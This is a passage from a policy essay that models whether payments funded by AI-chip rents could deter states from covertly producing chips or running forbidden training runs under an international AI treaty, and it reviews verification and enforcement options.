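Deforestation rose for two years after the suspension and fell sharply only after Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva replaced Bolsonaro in January 2023. The fund reopened at the same time, but Lula also restored the environmental inspections that Bolsonaro had weakened, which probably mattered more. The payment was tiny compared with Brazil's economy of almost $2 trillion, and Bolsonaro did not want the projects it paid for. The suspension also left more than half a billion dollars unused in the fund, some of which could have paid for firefighting and forest patrols.

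### Evidence from larger samples

Studies of economic sanctions, which include cuts in aid, also give reason for caution. Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott examined 115 cases between 1914 and 1990 and judged 40 at least partly successful. Pape reviewed those 40 in 1997 and accepted only five as successes. He argued that military force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others, and that in eight there was no adequate evidence that the target had made the concession. Both counts may understate the effect of threats because they leave out governments that gave in before sanctions began. Hungary's burst of legislation in 2022 shows that a threat can produce some results before anyone withholds money.

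Rewards seem to work better when they offer a state something it badly wants and does not yet have. Schimmelfennig and Scholtz (2008) followed 36 countries near the EU from 1988 to 2004 and compared changes in their democracy scores with what the EU offered them. They found a strong effect on the scores where the EU offered membership in return for reform, and a much weaker one where it offered only aid or closer ties. The EU may have made its best offers to countries that were already likely to reform, although the study adjusted for wealth and other influences. Hungary adopted many reforms to qualify for membership in 2004. Once it joined, the other members could no longer withhold membership, and Hungary gained a veto.

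## Could payments funded by chip rents deter covert chip production?

Governments would tax the scarcity rent created by the global cap on AI chips, and the proposed AI chip fund would pay each participating state a share every year for as long as it kept to the treaty. The fund could stop paying at any time, whereas the EU could not take membership back from Hungary once it had joined.

AI chips already earn enough to make the idea worth considering. Nvidia, which designs most of them, had net income of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Nvidia reported that data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of the revenue. This profit can't be used as an estimate of the rent under a cap, because it reflects Nvidia's lead over its competitors and a boom in demand,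 and leaves out what other firms earn from making Nvidia's processors and memory. A cap might raise the total rent by making chips scarcer, but the same treaty might lower it by banning some of the chips' most valuable uses.

### Who would receive the money?

| Possible recipient | What it would have to do | What it could gain by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| State whose factories make AI chips or their main parts | Keep to its quota and admit inspectors | Extra chips to sell or use |
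| State that gives up plans to make chips | Build no chip plant | Profits from a hidden plant, and less dependence on foreign suppliers |
| State that chips pass through | Check cargoes and resellers | Taxes, fees and bribes from smuggling |

The first group would include the United States, China, Taiwan and South Korea. Taiwan would need a special arrangement, because most governments do not recognise it as a state. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) suggests a precedent. Taiwan is outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts nuclear inspections under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

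For the second group, nobody can be sure that a government ever meant to build the plant it offers to give up. Paying for abandoned plans would encourage governments to announce more of them, much as the HFC-23 credits encouraged factories to make more waste gas.

Paying transit states would be cheap. If smugglers moved 50,000 chips a year through a country and earned $5,000 on each, they would make $250 million a year. If inspectors had a one-in-ten chance each year of exposing and ending the trade, a payment of about $280 million a year would outweigh that profit. But the smugglers would keep the profit while the government lost the payment, as with China's foam makers, so the money would help only if the government could control its traders.

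### How much secret production could a payment deter?

Suppose governments cap production at 10 million chips a year, and each chip costs $10,000 to make, including design, and sells for $40,000. The rent is then $30,000 a chip, or $300 billion a year, and a state with a 2% share receives $6 billion a year.

In the earlier deterrence model, with δ = 0.9, q = 0.1 and detection ending production, the payment must be at least 1.11 times the yearly gain from cheating, so a $6 billion payment deters a gain of up to $5.4 billion. A secret producer selling at the market price would gain $30,000 a chip. The payment would therefore deter a state that could secretly produce up to about 180,000 chips a year for sale, but a state that could produce more would expect to gain by cheating.

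The table shows how this limit changes with the chance of detection.

| Detection probability per year (q) | Limit if detection ends production | Limit if the state carries on openly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 900,000 chips | 164,000 chips |
| 0.1 | 180,000 chips | 95,000 chips |
| 0.02 | 36,000 chips | 31,000 chips |

If the state can keep making chips openly, better inspection soon stops helping. Even if inspectors caught every violation within a year, the limit would be only 180,000 chips. The state's payment equals the rent on 200,000 chips, so a state that can ignore the treaty earns more by making and selling well over that number than by accepting the payment.

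These figures leave out the cost of building a hidden plant, which is also a deterrent. If a plant cost $10 billion and could start production at once, the limit at q = 0.1 would rise from 180,000 to about 243,000 chips. Even without a treaty fund, the plant would have to make more than about 63,000 chips a year to be worth the risk of losing it.

### A higher chip price does not raise the limit

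It might seem that a more valuable chip would strengthen the fund, since the same 2% share would bring in more money. But the profit on a secret chip rises by the same proportion. Let N be the cap, r the rent per chip, s the state's share and m the number of chips it makes in secret each year. Its payment is sNr and its gain from cheating is mr. If detection ends production, compliance pays when:

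sNr ≥ mr(1−δ)/(δq)

The rent appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves:

m ≤ sNδq/(1−δ)

With the numbers above, the payment would deter up to 180,000 secret chips at any price. If the price rose from $40,000 to $70,000, the state's payment would double to $12 billion, but the profit on 180,000 secret chips would also double, from $5.4 billion to $10.8 billion. If governments tightened the cap to 5 million chips, a 2% share would deter only 90,000 secret ones, whatever the price.

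A secret producer would probably have higher costs than a legal one. If each secret chip cost $20,000 to make, the limit would be 270,000 chips at a price of $40,000 and 216,000 at $70,000. A higher price would then weaken deterrence, because the secret producer's extra cost would be smaller relative to the price.

How governments divide the rent matters more than its size. If they split it equally among 190 states, each would receive about $1.6 billion a year, enough to deter it from secretly making about 47,000 chips a year, and most of the money would go to states with no prospect of making any. Deterring a state able to make 1.5 million chips in secret would take about $50 billion a year, a sixth of all the rent. Better inspection that raised the probability of detection from 0.1 to 0.5 would reduce that to $10 billion, saving the fund $40 billion a year on that state alone.

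The largest chip-making states might collect more in tax than they received in payments. Suppose one state's factories made 8 million of the 10 million chips. Its companies would pay $240 billion a year in tax, and its government would get $6 billion back. The threat of losing $6 billion would do little to deter a government that could keep $240 billion by refusing to pass the tax on. Governments could reduce this risk by collecting the money from buyers, for instance by auctioning permits and having an independent trustee hold the proceeds. But the state's companies would still give up profits, so the state would need reasons other than money to join.

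### Chips that a state wants for itself

All this assumes that the secret chips are for sale. A government that wants them for its armed forces, or to train a forbidden AI model, gains whatever the chips allow it to do, and their market price is a poor measure of that gain.

The $6 billion payment still deters any project worth less than $5.4 billion a year to the state. For a project with 100,000 chips, that is $54,000 a chip per year. But a government that expects a decisive military advantage, or fears that a rival will get one first, may value the project far more. If it valued the project at $100 billion a year, the fund would have to pay it $111 billion, more than a third of all the rent. The government might also refuse to put a price on its security, as North Korea perhaps did.

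A higher rent does help here, because it raises the payment without changing what the project is worth. But if demand for chips fell and the price dropped to the cost of production, the payments would disappear. Smugglers would lose interest at the same time, but a government with a secret military project would not. The fund would need a reserve to keep paying through such a fall.

Detection may also come too late. Even if inspectors close the plant, the state may have hidden the chips it has already made.

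### How could inspectors find secret production?

Making advanced AI chips depends on very few companies. Scher and colleagues report that TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and that most AI chips use a manufacturing process that probably only two or three of its plants can run. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that these plants need to print the finest circuits. Most AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. Two or three companies dominate the HBM market.

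Many steps in making AI chips have between one and three manufacturers, whereas each type of sensitive equipment that nuclear exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59 (Belfield 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). This makes the chips easier to track than nuclear equipment, though how much easier depends on how a state cheats.

**Hiding a new plant** is probably the hardest method. The state needs lithography machines, whose maker knows where it delivered them, and a steady supply of HBM. It also has to build and power a large factory, which gives other states several years to notice before the plant makes its first chip. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) argues that states can learn roughly what other states are investing in computing and power without any cooperation. A 10% yearly chance of detection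 may therefore be too low for a full-scale plant that relies on foreign suppliers. The chance would be lower for a state that makes its own machines and memory.

**Under-reporting at a known plant** avoids most of these problems, since the plant already has its machines and a reason to buy materials. The state could report some working chips as faulty. Many chips come off the production line faulty, and the share that work, called the yield, varies widely. Suppose a factory makes 1 million memory stacks a year and 30% of them work. If it reports a yield of 25%, it can divert 50,000 working stacks without changing its purchases or electricity use, and satellite images would show nothing unusual. Inspectors would have to test the rejects themselves, or watch the factory's own tests and count the stacks it destroys.

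The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would enable inspectors to do this. It covers making processors and high-bandwidth memory, followed by testing, packaging and assembly, and it would halt AI chip production at any plant that inspectors could not monitor. The draft cites the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving a missile factory. Chips are harder to check because they are small and it is hard to tell what they can do by looking at them.

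**Diverting finished chips** requires no secret production. A company reports the right number of chips, and some then disappear on the way to a customer. Belfield proposes giving each chip a unique identity and recording every transfer in a register, checked by random audits, so that the last recorded holder is responsible for a missing chip. Tracking these chips is manageable because the most advanced AI chips are fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, and reports from six companies would be enough to start.

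Smugglers earn less if buyers must pay the tax before a chip leaves the factory, because a smuggler who buys the chip has then already paid $40,000 and earns only what a banned customer will pay above that. If buyers pay the tax on delivery, anyone who takes a chip from the warehouse gains the full $30,000 rent.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues for tracking chips rather than relying on searches for secret data centres, which may be hard to find. Inspectors could start by counting chips and installing cameras. Later, chips might report their location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from that server. But someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location, so this method would need chips that are much harder to tamper with.

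People who work on a secret project may be the best source of evidence for all three methods. The draft treaty would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. Scher and colleagues also mention paying whistleblowers, but warn that governments may see this as bribing their citizens to betray them.

The draft's weakest point is probably its rule for inspecting suspicious sites. A state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only if the treaty's Executive Council agreed by consensus. The Council's first members would be the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of itself. Both would also gather their own intelligence, and the chance of catching either country in a violation would depend heavily on the quality of the other's intelligence.

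### China's growing production

China matters most to this assessment because it is building its own supply chain. Analysts expect Chinese-designed AI chips to supply 90% of the country's market (Tom's Hardware, *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*). Deng reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (2026) that the two companies were set to dominate the market for AI servers. Huawei's Eric Xu says the company's Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026).

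Memory is still a bottleneck. CNews reports that Chinese firms raised the prices of new AI chips by up to 50% as memory from the world's main producers became more expensive (*Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ*, 2026). CXMT, China's leading memory maker, has begun producing small quantities of HBM3E, an advanced type of high-bandwidth memory, according to The Information (*China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*). In late October 2026, Reuters reported that CXMT planned to begin regular production even though as few as 20% of its chips were usable (*China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, 2026). Popa puts the yield at 20% to 30%, compared with around 70% at South Korea's SK Hynix (*CXMT to start AI memory production*, 2026). Hess notes that foreign governments are also restricting CXMT's imports of critical equipment as it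 tries to expand (*CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, 2026).

A low and changing yield would make under-reporting hard to spot. If CXMT's yield rose from 25% to 70%, the same production lines would produce almost three times as many good chips, and inspectors who relied on last year's figure would miss most of the increase.

Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that in late November no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, but Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the manufacturer. This doesn't violate a treaty, because none exists, but it shows that a major company can sell an important component without outsiders knowing who made it. A treaty could require every maker to declare its HBM and treat any undeclared supply as grounds for an inspection.

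China would also be expensive to deter. It could probably expand production well beyond any quota it accepted, and its government wants self-sufficiency in critical technologies. Huawei is leading that effort, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026). A government that values making its own chips for strategic reasons will want to be paid more than the profit it loses by limiting production.

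### What do the treaty drafts offer?

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, states that comply would get access to AI chips rather than payments. Members could make and own the chips under supervision, and the treaty's technical body would normally approve sales between members and refuse sales to outsiders. Members of the Executive Council would fund the treaty's budget.

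The draft treaty allows the Council to limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. The limit is meant to stop a state from building up spare capacity and then leaving the treaty, so it would leave room to replace old chips and add a few more. The draft does not tax the rent created by the limit, which would presumably go to the chip companies. A payment fund would fit fairly easily into this part of the draft.

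A fund would fit less well with the draft's fallback. The notes on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, suggest banning all new AI chips if monitoring production and preventing smuggling prove impossible. Such a ban would end the fund's income just as secret chips became most valuable.

Under the draft treaty, an accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. A state that left the treaty would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large groups of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced ones.

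Suspending payments would let the Council respond to a violation too serious for extra monitoring but not serious enough for sanctions. A suspension would also be easier to reverse than an attack on a factory. But the Council acts only by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto a finding against itself, and neither would have much reason to fear losing its share. An independent trustee with fixed rules for stopping payments would make the threat more credible, but it is doubtful that either government would accept one.

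### Withholding chips instead of money

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that an international agency had not found compliant with its safety rules. A state that later complied could start buying again. The agreement would need only a handful of supplier countries and would not have to raise billions of dollars a year.

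A chip cutoff would also put more pressure on the states that payments are worst at deterring. Suppose a state imports 200,000 chips a year at $40,000 each. If each chip is worth $60,000 to it, a cutoff costs it $4 billion a year, less than the $6 billion payment in the earlier example. If the state wants them for strategic reasons and values them at $200,000 each, a cutoff costs it $32 billion a year. A state loses more from a cutoff the more it wants AI, while the payment stays the same however badly it wants to cheat.

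Belfield notes that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because newer models soon make them obsolete. A supplier can therefore keep the option of withholding later chips, as a fund that pays in tranches can withhold later payments. Scher and colleagues point out that a chip factory, by contrast, can produce for many years, while chips last only a few. They would require the Council's unanimous approval for every transfer of chipmaking equipment. Rewarding a state with lithography machines would be like paying the whole grant at the start, because once the machines are running, the suppliers can withhold only spare parts, repairs and newer models.

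The threat works only against states that depend on imports. Belfield acknowledges that it would encourage smuggling, domestic production and ways of training AI with fewer chips. It might also anger states such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which buy many chips but had no effective regulation of advanced AI when Belfield wrote. A state that could no longer buy chips legally would also have more reason to make them in secret.

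In 2024 Belfield judged that domestic production was years if not decades away. China's progress since then has weakened that judgment for AI processors, though less for HBM and the machines that make both. Export controls have also removed part of the threat, because suppliers cannot threaten to withhold what they already refuse to sell. With China, they would first have to offer to relax the controls, and then be ready to restore them. Belfield sees this as an advantage of the agreement, because it would let China regain access by complying, which existing controls do not.

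A country that imports all its AI chips therefore has more to fear from losing access to them than from losing a payment, especially if it wants the chips badly. Payments are better suited to a transit state that uses few advanced chips, or to a producer that no longer needs to import them.

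## Could the same payments deter a covert AI training run?

A secret training run needs to succeed only once, whereas a secret chip plant has to run for years to repay its cost, and inspectors can close it at any point. In training, a developer feeds data through an AI model and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Training can take as little as a few weeks, so the run may finish before anyone notices it. The finished model is a file that fits on a few portable drives, so if inspectors find it later, the government can surrender one copy and keep another. And if the model gives the country a lasting military or economic lead, cutting off its payments won't remove that lead.

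### Deterring a one-time prize

The earlier deterrence model assumed that a cheating state gains something every year. Suppose instead that a secret project takes T years and then yields a single prize worth B. The state receives a payment of p at the start of each year. Inspectors detect the project with probability q each year, and detection ends both the project and the payments. Completing the project also ends the payments, because other states see what the new AI model can do.

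Let x = δ(1−q), which combines the chance of escaping detection for a year with the discount for waiting a year. A cheating state expects payments worth p(1−xᵀ)/(1−x) while the project lasts, and then a prize worth xᵀB in today's money. A complying state's payments are worth p/(1−δ). Compliance therefore pays when:

B ≤ [p/(1−δ) − p(1−xᵀ)/(1−x)]/xᵀ

If p = $10 billion and δ = 0.9, permanent compliance is worth $100 billion. For a two-year project with q = 0.2, x is 0.72. The state would expect $17.2 billion in payments during the project and would give up the other $82.8 billion. It has to wait two years for the prize and may get caught first, so each dollar of the prize is worth 52 cents today. The payments therefore deter the project if the prize is worth less than about $160 billion.

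The table gives the largest prize that payments of $10 billion a year can deter.

| Detection probability per year (q) | One-year project | Two-year project | Five-year project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | $102 billion | $104 billion | $113 billion |
| 0.1 | $111 billion | $125 billion | $188 billion |
| 0.2 | $125 billion | $160 billion | $368 billion |
| 0.5 | $200 billion | $422 billion | $4.5 trillion |

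Two of the assumptions are favorable to the fund. A state that kept its finished model secret could go on collecting payments indefinitely, which would lower every limit in the table by $100 billion and leave the payments deterring almost nothing at q = 0.02. Detection may also fail to stop the run. If the state carried on openly, it would lose its payments but still win the prize. The limit for a two-year project would then be about $102 billion at q = 0.2 and $106 billion at q = 0.5, so better inspection would add little deterrence unless somebody could halt the project once inspectors found it.

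A government may also think a covert training run is worth far more than any of these limits. To deter a two-year project worth $10 trillion at q = 0.2, the fund would have to pay that one state about $626 billion a year, more than twice the whole $300 billion rent in the earlier example.

Fear of a rival makes cheating harder to deter. Suppose a government values its own secret model at $100 billion if its rival is honest, but at $1 trillion if the rival is cheating, because it would otherwise face a hostile power with a better model. At q = 0.2, the payments deter cheating worth up to $160 billion, so the government will cheat if it thinks the chance that its rival is cheating is above about 7%. At q = 0.5, that threshold rises to about 36%. Inspection deters cheating both by making the government's own project riskier and by reassuring it about its rival.

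### How much hardware does a forbidden run need?

The 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs that take more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would forbid training another model like it from scratch.

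To enforce the ban, the draft would also prohibit keeping more than 16 H100s, or other chips with the same total computing power, outside monitored sites. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard for comparison. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The next table shows why the limit on unmonitored chips is so low. It assumes each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its peak speed. The last column draws on *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which examines how small a data centre can be before each detection method fails.

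| Hidden H100s | Cost of chips | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations | How visible the site is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $0.5 million | 5 years | 500 years | No distinctive outward signs |
| 100 | $3 million | 10 months | 80 years | Fits in a 12-metre container |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 1 month | 8 years | Cooling equipment like a hotel's or hospital's |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 3 days | 10 months | Satellites usually find it unless the owner conceals it |
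| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 7 hours | 1 month | Difficult to conceal |

A state could also start from an existing model and train it further. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the draft limits such additional training to 10²³ operations. A hundred H100s in a container would pass that limit in about a month.

Better algorithms make the problem harder because they reduce the computation needed to reach a given ability. In December, Kaplan shared Anthropic's training data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new performance records. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan credited rapid algorithmic progress. By the table's figures, 10,000 hidden H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in under a year.

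The disclosure matters more for some treaty proposals than for others. The draft bans training above 10²⁴ operations, which would cover models well below 10²⁶. But Koopmanschap and Barten list two other proposals that ban training above 10²⁷ and require a licence above 10²⁵. A state could have trained most of the 2026 Claude models without coming near that ban. Anthropic has argued since June that rules for large developers should start at 10²⁵, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

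If better algorithms cut the computation needed for training to a third each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ in 2030. About 120 H100s could then train it in ten months. To address this, the draft would restrict research on better algorithms as well as training. Algorithmic progress may help a small hidden cluster less than this calculation suggests. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help small training runs little and large ones much more.

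Commenters on the forum LessWrong disagreed about how much Anthropic's figures change. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called them really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computation. One reply pointed out that the claim covers only most of the models, and that the strongest may have taken more computation. This is fair, but treaty designers also have to plan for next year's algorithms, which will probably need less.

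Cheaper training would also strain the fund, because more states would be able to cheat as the hardware requirement fell. Paying 30 of them $10 billion each would use up the entire $300 billion rent.

### Can inspectors find the chips?

Chips made before a treaty are harder to find than those made afterwards. Koopmanschap and Barten think a registry of new chips would work today, leaving inspectors to search only for the older ones. The research group Epoch AI has linked about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for.

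Satellites can find a data centre of 10,000 H100s because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers, which look out of place on a small building. One image classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10,000-chip figure rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. But they say nobody can rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

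Splitting up the chips would make them even harder to find. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that developers are getting better at training one model across many smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state trying to evade a ban would do this, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

A state could also do a banned training run on chips that inspectors already know about. To catch this, Scher and Thiergart propose that data centres record what their chips did, and that inspectors rerun a sample of the work to check those records. The operator would also have to show that the chips had too few hours left over for a banned run. Inspectors would need to rerun the work on computers that both sides trust, which will be hard to arrange.

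Another method is to limit the connections between groups of chips. The chips in a group of 128, for example, could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. The slow connection is enough for answering users' questions, but not for sharing the updates that a large training run produces. Engineers could probably build this with small changes to existing equipment.

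The ban on algorithm research is the hardest rule to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers detecting forbidden research by scanning everything people ask AI models to do. But users can disguise their work, and running a model takes few chips. Scanning would therefore give high confidence only if it covered virtually all the relevant clusters.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as deployable today, though they are labour-intensive and cannot monitor a site continuously. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe methods that governments could introduce in about a year to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. Scher and Thiergart caution that most of the other methods they surveyed need years of development.

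None of this research gives a yearly probability of detection, so the 0.2 and 0.5 used above are assumptions. The probability would probably be higher than 0.2 for a project with 100,000 chips, a power station's worth of electricity and hundreds of staff, but it might be well below 0.1 for a container of chips with a small, loyal team.

### How long would a decisive project take?

The time a covert project needs depends on what the state wants from it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a proposal called Plan A in July 2026, in which the United States and China jointly control the chip supply and inspect each other's data centres. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

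On today's figures, 1.5% is about 300,000 chips. If each matched an H100, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in ten days, so a hidden project could copy a 2026 model almost immediately. The decade is how long it would need to get far ahead of the large, legal projects that Plan A allows to continue.

Payments of $10 billion a year would deter a ten-year covert project with a prize worth up to about $1.75 trillion at q = 0.2, but only up to about $138 billion at q = 0.02. A treaty that lets open projects advance may therefore be easier to protect with payments than one that freezes them, since a secret project would have more catching up to do. But the open projects may themselves become dangerous. The ten-year estimate is also uncertain. *additional research for plan a* says team members had different intuitions about covert projects, and Anthropic's later disclosure suggests that such projects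 may need less computation than people thought.

### Who might cheat?

Firms receive nothing from the fund, so a cutoff would affect them only through their government, as with China's foam makers. The payments could give that government a reason to inspect the country's data centres, unless it wanted a forbidden model itself.

Many small states could afford the hardware for a covert training run. A thousand H100s cost about $31 million and could perform 10²⁴ operations in a month. But most small states would gain little from training a model with them, because anyone can already download DeepSeek-R1, which took four times as much computation. A modest payment would probably outweigh the benefit of training a similar model in secret.

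The threat is strongest against states that rely on the fund for a large part of their budget. If such a state received $1.6 billion a year, an equal share of the rent in the earlier example, the payments would deter a two-year project worth up to about $26 billion at q = 0.2. Few poor countries could expect that much from a secret model of their own. However, a richer government that wanted to hide its chips in one of these countries might offer it more than the fund does.

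The United States and China have the most chips, the most engineers and the strongest strategic reasons to cheat. They also need the money least, because each has an economy worth many trillions of dollars and losing $10 billion a year would hardly affect its budget.

### Who could withhold money from the United States or China?

An independent trustee could bypass the American and Chinese vetoes in the draft treaty only if both governments agreed to let it act against them. Even then, much of the fund's income might come from the state the trustee was trying to punish.

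Suppose the United States and China each collected 40% of the fund's income. If the trustee stopped paying one of them, that government could keep the money it collected. Payments to everyone else would fall by roughly 40%, so a limit of $160 billion for each of the other states would drop to about $96 billion. Punishing one great power would make cheating more attractive to all the smaller states. Collecting the money from buyers instead would help only partly, because both governments could order their own companies not to pay.

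The most credible thing the United States and China can each withhold is their own restraint. If either cheated, the other could resume large training runs. This threat requires no committee and no preparation, but carrying it out ends the treaty. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a* rates the breakdown of a deal as a bigger and more neglected risk than covert projects, so ending the deal is a poor response to a small or doubtful violation.

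### Deposits of money and of computers

Both governments could also put money in escrow. In the model, a $100 billion deposit on which the state keeps the interest has the same effect as payments of $10 billion a year, so adding one would double the limit for a two-year project from $160 billion to about $320 billion at q = 0.2. Deterring a project with a $10 trillion prize would take a deposit of about $6 trillion on top of the payments, and no government is likely to hand over that much. A deposit could still deter smaller violations, such as hiding a few thousand chips from the registry.

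The two countries could put their computers at risk instead of cash. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a proposal for each side to hold switches that could disable the other's new data centres. Alternatively, the United States could build data centres in Mongolia and China could build them in Canada, where the other side could destroy the machines without bloodshed. Unlike a cash deposit, this bond becomes more valuable as AI does. But it puts only the declared machines at risk, not hidden ones, and a false alarm or a hacked switch could destroy a lot of legitimate computing.

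### Paying for inspections

A fund could also pay states for admitting inspectors, rather than for proving that they have never trained a forbidden model. A state would earn its yearly payment by registering its chips, allowing cameras in its data centres and opening suspicious buildings to inspectors at short notice. If it turned inspectors away, the fund would know at once. This resembles the Montreal Protocol's rule on baseline data, which worked on Mauritania because everyone could see whether the data had arrived.

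Better access could greatly reduce the payments needed for deterrence. At q = 0.1, payments of $10 billion a year deter a two-year project worth up to $125 billion. If better access raised q to 0.5, the same payments would deter a project worth up to $422 billion. Without better access, the fund would have to pay almost $34 billion a year to deter a project that valuable. Better access would therefore save about $24 billion a year for each state that needed that much deterrence. By comparison, Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of Plan A, put the initial cost of verification hardware at less than $10 billion in total.

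A state that is paid for access might open its declared sites, take the money and hide its project elsewhere. The fund should therefore pay most for inspections of places that the state has not declared. A state hiding a valuable project would still refuse those inspections, but its refusal would be a warning to other governments, which could then focus their intelligence services on that state.

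The United States and China may not need cash, because each would gain from seeing inside the other's data centres. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its talks with Beijing to prepare verification measures. It also reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. For poorer states, the fund could pay for equipment and trained staff, which would also help those that want to comply but can't yet track their chips.

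### Sharing the benefits of AI

Under Plan A, other countries would follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the permitted AI models and a share of the wealth they create. *Introducing Plan A* describes this offer as more a nice gesture than a necessity, because no other country could do much with AI alone. That may underestimate what a country could do alone in ten years, when training will be cheaper.

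Cash and shared access both give a state something to lose by cheating, but shared access also reduces what it could gain. Suppose a secret model is worth $250 billion to a state, including $150 billion from medicine, software and other civilian uses. If the treaty already supplies those uses, cheating would gain the state only the remaining $100 billion, which is within the $160 billion limit. Shared access cannot replace the model's military value, which depends on other countries not having the same capability.

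How easily access can be withdrawn also depends on how the treaty provides it. If a state uses the models over a network, their operators can cut off its access after a violation. If it receives the weights, it keeps them even if it later violates the treaty. A data centre on its territory is somewhere in between, because the government could seize the machines but would still need repairs and newer chips from abroad. The shared models would also need monitoring, since a state could use them to look for better training methods.

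### Are stronger penalties necessary?

A penalty beyond lost payments raises the limit, especially when detection is likely. For a two-year project, sanctions that would cost a violator $1 trillion if it were caught before finishing would add about $600 billion to the limit at q = 0.2 and about $3.2 trillion at q = 0.5. Both figures assume that detection stops the run. If it doesn't, a government with a powerful new model may be able to withstand the sanctions or threaten the states that impose them.

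The main argument that only stronger penalties can deter a covert run is that a government expecting a decisive advantage would give up $10 billion a year to get it. Other states would therefore have to be able to stop the run itself, for instance by the sabotage, seizures or strikes that the draft treaty provides for. But a threat to attack a data centre in a nuclear-armed country may not be believable, and a mistaken attack could start a war.

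The opposing view is that payments help earlier, by giving states a reason to join the treaty, register their chips and admit inspectors. A state that has done all this has fewer places to hide a project and less cause to fear that others are hiding one. On this view, the fund's success depends on how many chips it brings under inspection, and other penalties are needed to prevent a determined government from cheating. This seems the more realistic use of the money. It would still miss chips that a great power had hidden before the treaty began, because no payment for access would persuade that government to reveal them.
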